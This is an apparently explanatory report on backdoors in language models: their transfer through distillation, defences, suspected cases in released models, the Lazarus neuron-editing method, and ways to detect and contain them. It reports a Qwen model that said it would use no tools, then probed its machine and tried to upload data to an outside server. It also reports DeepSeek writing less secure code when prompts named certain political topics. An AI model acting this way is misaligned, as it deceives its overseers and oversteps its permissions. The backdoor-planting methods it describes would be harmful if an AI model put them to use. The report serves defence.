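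### Conditions and outcomes

The table compares the main experiments by how the student was exposed to the backdoor. The last column shows how often the payload appeared without the trigger or, for images, how often the trigger worked on a student distilled under clean conditions.

| Circumstances | Experiment | Payload with trigger | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger words rare in the data | Six older backdoors, De Muri and colleagues | 1–6% | 1–4% |
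| Trigger words common in the data | French replies, De Muri and colleagues | 50–69% | 2–3% |
| Trigger words common in the data | Harmful requests, De Muri and colleagues | 21–63% | 5–45% |
| Teacher prepared for distillation | BackWeak, Wang and Zhao | 61–99.9% | 2–5% |
| Clean teacher, poisoned images | Most effective alterations on CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues | 99–100% | 3–4% |
| Generated images only | One generator, ten attacks, Hong and colleagues | 0–97% | 0–18% |

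An owner can find out where the inputs came from and whether they are genuine, but can't tell which common words an unknown trigger contains or whether the teacher's maker fine-tuned it slowly to make a backdoor transferable.

### Choosing and filtering the distillation data

When distillation would otherwise use generated data, the best-supported defence is to use genuine data from a trusted source. For owners who have no genuine data, Hong and colleagues propose a two-stage defence.

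The first stage filters the generated images. It makes copies of the teacher and shuffles the channels in their last layers, which disrupts most of what the teacher uses to recognise ordinary images. A backdoor often depends on only a few channels and can survive this. If the shuffled copies still give an image the same class as the teacher, the defence treats the image as suspicious and steers the generator away from it. When the images come from a fixed collection, the defence instead reduces the influence of suspicious images on the student.

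The second stage looks for a backdoor that the student has learned anyway. It searches for one small change $\delta$ that alters the student's outputs on as many images as possible, and trains the student to ignore it:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S_\theta(x)\,\|\,S_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

Against a trigger shaped like a watermark, the two stages worked better together than either did alone. The attack success rate fell from 94% to 57% with only an unselected shuffle, to 44% with only the second stage, and to 23% with both. Across all ten triggers, the full defence left success rates between 0% and 33%.

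The next table compares this defence with other measures. The figures for Hong and colleagues are averages over ten attacks, calculated from their detailed results.

| Measure | Backdoor | Attack success in student | Clean accuracy of student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 genuine images instead of generated ones | Ten image attacks | 48% to 6% | 78% to 76% |
| Hong and colleagues' defence, with generated images | Ten image attacks | 48% to 10% | 78% to 72% |
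| Repairing the teacher first with Neural Attention Distillation | BackWeak, three teachers | 97–99% to 3–10% | 89–90% to 84–86% |
| Temperature of 1 instead of 5 | BackWeak | 97% to 21% | 90% to 89% |
| Giving the teacher's outputs a weight of 10% instead of 50% | BackWeak | 97% to 19% | 90% to 90% |
| ShareGPT instead of Alpaca | Common words, French replies | 63% to 13% | not reported |

Using genuine images worked better than the special defence and reduced accuracy less. Repairing the teacher before distillation was the most effective measure against BackWeak. It lowered the teachers' accuracy by 9 to 24 percentage points, but the students recovered most of the loss because they also learned from correct labels. For the same reason, lowering the weight given to the teacher barely reduced accuracy in this experiment. This approach requires labels, and an owner who has plenty of them may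 not need the teacher at all.

Chen and colleagues built a defence for student models that copy a teacher's features. They noticed that internal activity varied more in backdoored image classifiers than in clean ones. They therefore added a term to the training objective that reduces this variation. They report that the attack success rate fell by 85% on average, and that the defence also worked against attackers who adapted to it.

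Wang and Zhao, by contrast, did not design BackWeak to survive a repaired teacher or a lower temperature. An attacker who expects either measure may find a backdoor that still passes through distillation, so these figures don't set an upper limit on the risk.

Filtering is less promising when the inputs look normal. Ma and colleagues suggest rejecting images whose predicted class changes under small transformations, and looking for groups of similar images that the teacher assigns to an unrelated class, but tested neither idea. De Muri and colleagues tested no defences, although leaving out instructions with trigger words weakened the backdoor in their frequency experiment. They knew which words to leave out. An owner who doesn't would have to guess, and removing every instruction that contains a word as common as "given" would be impractical.

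## Released models: what has been observed, and what checks beyond testing add

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors described so far, mostly in models they had built for the purpose. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a trigger in the weights of a released model. US officials fear that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, contain backdoors that leak users' information. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, nobody has shown this with solid evidence.

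Malware in model files is a separate problem from backdoors in the weights. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), an attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model file or its metadata, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. Malware scanners are the first defence against this, but a file that passes a scan can still have a backdoor in its weights, because the backdoor contains no such code.

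Researchers have shown that planting and distributing a backdoor is easy. In 2023, Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a demonstration by security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model reliably write code that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine.

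### Suspicious behaviour in released models

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, has shown behaviour that resembles a response to a trigger. The security company CrowdStrike tested the downloaded weights for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), which ruled out any effect from filters on DeepSeek's own service. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the instructions and ran each combination five times. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instructions named no client or place, and in 27.2% when they specified an industrial control system in Tibet.

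That comparison is weak evidence by itself because each rate comes from only about 250 answers, which gives the difference a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Among the 120 altered versions, one or two would probably show a rise this large by chance. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure. That finding is better evidence if it combines results from many versions.

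CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow official Chinese positions gave these words negative associations, which then affected unrelated tasks. That would make the weakness a natural trojan. The effect is much smaller than that of the trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, which fits this explanation, but an attacker might also prefer a small effect because it is easy to deny.

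The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must come from the weights. DeepSeek may well have intended the refusals, but they are much easier to notice than flawed code.

In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one American one. As Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports, three of the Chinese models wrote more flawed code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and Qwen3-Coder's code had about 130% more vulnerabilities. The other Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five. Booz Allen calls the results a snapshot from one experiment and says its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion.

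These models also offer some evidence on distillation outside the laboratory. CrowdStrike found much the same bias, often in a more extreme form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's answers, though some of the bias could have come from the Llama model. The company CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a model for financial work. According to Semafor, the teacher's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student's answer was that there was. The student's training probably contained few questions about the camps, in which case the result fits the experiments with rare triggers.

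### An upload to Beijing

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by asking it to write a rule to detect malicious downloads, a routine security task. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model wrote that it would use no tools, then inspected the machine and tried to upload a test string to a storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because the test environment had no outside connection. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

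Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. At that rate, 10,000 test calls would have at most a 10% chance of including at least one instance, but a service handling ten million calls a week could have up to 100 instances in that time.

Cohere then gave the model the beginning of the model's own earlier command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model tried to contact an address that supplies cloud servers with temporary access keys. Critics cited in The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* objected that this steers the model towards the behaviour. The experiment measures how the model finishes such a command once it has started one, and gives little evidence of how often it starts one. Cohere, which sells competing models, replied that the model had made the original attempt without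 being given the start of the command, and published its raw records.

Outside researchers thought the upload was probably a by-product of training. If Alibaba had trained the model in thousands of practice environments that saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was a leftover from training or a deliberate mechanism, and said that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can tell (The Vanguard USA, *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload*, 2026).

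### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Before anyone can report a backdoor, the trigger has to appear, someone has to notice the payload, and someone has to trace it to the weights. An attacker who uses the trigger against only a few chosen targets makes the first two steps unlikely, and a backdoor triggered by a future date can't be noticed yet. In the Qwen case, the trigger appeared and someone noticed the payload, but no one traced it to the weights.

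Suppose that 1% of released models are backdoored, and that any backdoor has a 10% chance of coming to light. The probability that a model with no reports against it is backdoored is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99} \approx 0.9\%,$$

which is hardly lower than before. If 90% of backdoors came to light, the probability would fall to 0.1%. Nobody knows the true figure, but it is probably low for backdoors that attackers use sparingly.

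### What official bodies and developers claim

Government evaluations of open-weight models have focused on what the models can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute later examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports mixed performance on safeguards and security. A model can do well or badly in any of these areas whether or not it contains a hidden trigger.

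Governments can restrict a model without first showing that it has a backdoor. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to The Indian Express.

In February 2026 Microsoft, which sells access to models, told The Hacker News (2026) that the signals behind its Haystack scanner could reliably flag backdoors with few false positives, although the team had tested the scanner on only 13 clean models. In November it was more cautious, advising model repositories to warn users that "passing an audit does not guarantee safe behavior" (quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*).

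### Lazarus

The November advice came with a study by Microsoft researchers on how little of a model an attacker has to change. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters by editing fewer than ten neurons in each, without retraining. They call the method Lazarus. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the main idea by itself.

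The trigger can be an ordinary string anywhere in an agent's working text, and the payload is a short command. In the smallest model, the trigger worked in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions. In more than 2,000 sessions without the trigger, the payload never appeared, so by the rule of three, the false trigger rate for sessions like these is below about 0.15%. Success rates in the other models varied more. Most of the figures come from checking whether the model predicted the payload at the right point in a recorded session, and Zeng and colleagues say tests with freely acting agents are still needed.

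Standard evaluations would probably not have exposed the edits. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, the clean Qwen3.6-27B scored 65.8% and two edited versions scored 65.4% and 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the edited versions each solved 37 of 88 tasks and the clean one solved 41, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. An attacker must be able to change the model's stored weights, which a compromised account or storage system could allow. A company's own models are therefore exposed as well as downloaded ones.

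Zeng and colleagues tried to detect the edits without using the original weights. They had two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, inspect 114 edited and 103 clean models for up to two hours each. They also built a statistical detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights and tested it on 35 edited and 31 clean models.

| Examiner | Edited models: flagged / called clean / no decision | Clean models: flagged / called clean / no decision |
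|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% / 0% / 27% | 1% / 0% / 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% / 41% / 3% | 2% / 93% / 5% |
| Statistical detector | 91% / 9% / – | 10% / 90% / – |

Astra never classified a model as clean. Opus did, but 47 of the models it classified as clean had been edited. If 1% of models were backdoored in this way, a "clean" verdict from Opus would lower the risk only to about 0.4%. A "clean" result from the statistical detector would lower it to 0.1%, but fewer than one in ten of the models it flagged would have a backdoor. The detector's false-positive rate is also uncertain, because three errors in 31 trials are consistent with a true rate from 2% to 26%.

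These figures may not hold for other attacks. All the edited models were made from three originals using the same kind of edit, and Zeng and colleagues based some of the detector's measurements on what they knew that edit does to the weights.

Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft's article gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for the AI audits it recommends. The paper does give laboratory rates, so his criticism applies to the article and to the lack of figures from actual use. He also pointed out that a scanner that catches experimental edits may not catch an attacker who designs around it, and the paper doesn't answer this objection.

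Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe, and that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights.

### Evidence about a model's history

Even a perfect examination of the weights would not detect some backdoors, such as the one Bogdanov and colleagues built. Evidence about how a model was made can answer questions that no test of the model can, but each kind of evidence requires trusting someone or something.

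| Evidence | What it can establish | What it assumes | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | Nobody has changed the file since the signer approved it | The signer is honest and has kept the signing key safe | A backdoor planted before signing |
| Comparison with a declared base model | Which weights differ from the base | The base is genuine and has no backdoor | A backdoor already in the base |
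| Records of training data | Which examples the developer used | The records are complete and true | A direct edit to the weights |
| Reproducible training | The stated data and procedure produce these weights | The data, code and random numbers are trustworthy | Poison in the recorded data |

A developer signs a model the way a phone maker signs an update. The signature can also cover a statement of the model's origins, earlier versions and later fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues stress that a signature shows who signed a file and whether the file has changed, but not whether the model is safe. Users also need to keep checking the file after they receive it, because an attacker could edit the copy on the user's server. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Microsoft is working on signatures and automatic weight analysis for Foundry, its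 AI model platform.

Comparing weights is most conclusive when the vendor claims to supply an exact copy of the original model. A single changed weight then disproves the claim, so the comparison would reveal a Lazarus edit. But many downloaded models have been fine-tuned or compressed, which can change nearly every weight. If the vendor has only compressed the model, a customer may be able to compress the original with the same settings and compare the results.

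Fine-tuned models are harder to examine, because the examiner has to tell legitimate changes from malicious ones. Microsoft advises that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while planting neurons involves large changes to a few groups of weights. That rule fits Lazarus, but a backdoor planted through fine-tuning can be as diffuse as the legitimate changes. Khilar's method also compared suspect models with their originals, and it failed against attackers who had prepared for it.

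Training records would be most useful once someone has noticed suspicious behaviour. In the Qwen case, they could show whether Alibaba's practice environments stored files on the Beijing server. They are less useful for finding a backdoor nobody suspects, because an examiner might have to recognise a few hundred poisoned documents among millions.

With reproducible training, an independent party repeats the whole training process from its records and checks that it yields the same weights. This would expose a later edit such as Lazarus, since the recorded process wouldn't produce it. But repeating a large training run costs about as much as the original, and small differences in how hardware orders its calculations can prevent an exact match. A repeated run would also reproduce any backdoor that came from the recorded data or, like Goldwasser and colleagues' Fourier-feature backdoor, from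 the recorded random numbers.

### Limiting the harm

Owners can limit what a backdoor could do even if they don't know whether a model has one. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolated environments, restricting outgoing network traffic, and having a person approve high-impact actions. Cohere's isolated environment stopped the Qwen upload even though nobody had expected the upload or could explain it.

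These limits don't help when the payload is something the agent is allowed to do, such as writing code with a subtle flaw. Zeng and colleagues also recommend logging commands, file changes and network calls, which can expose a backdoor after it acts. A log with nothing suspicious in it, like a test that finds no backdoor, is evidence only about the inputs the agent received.
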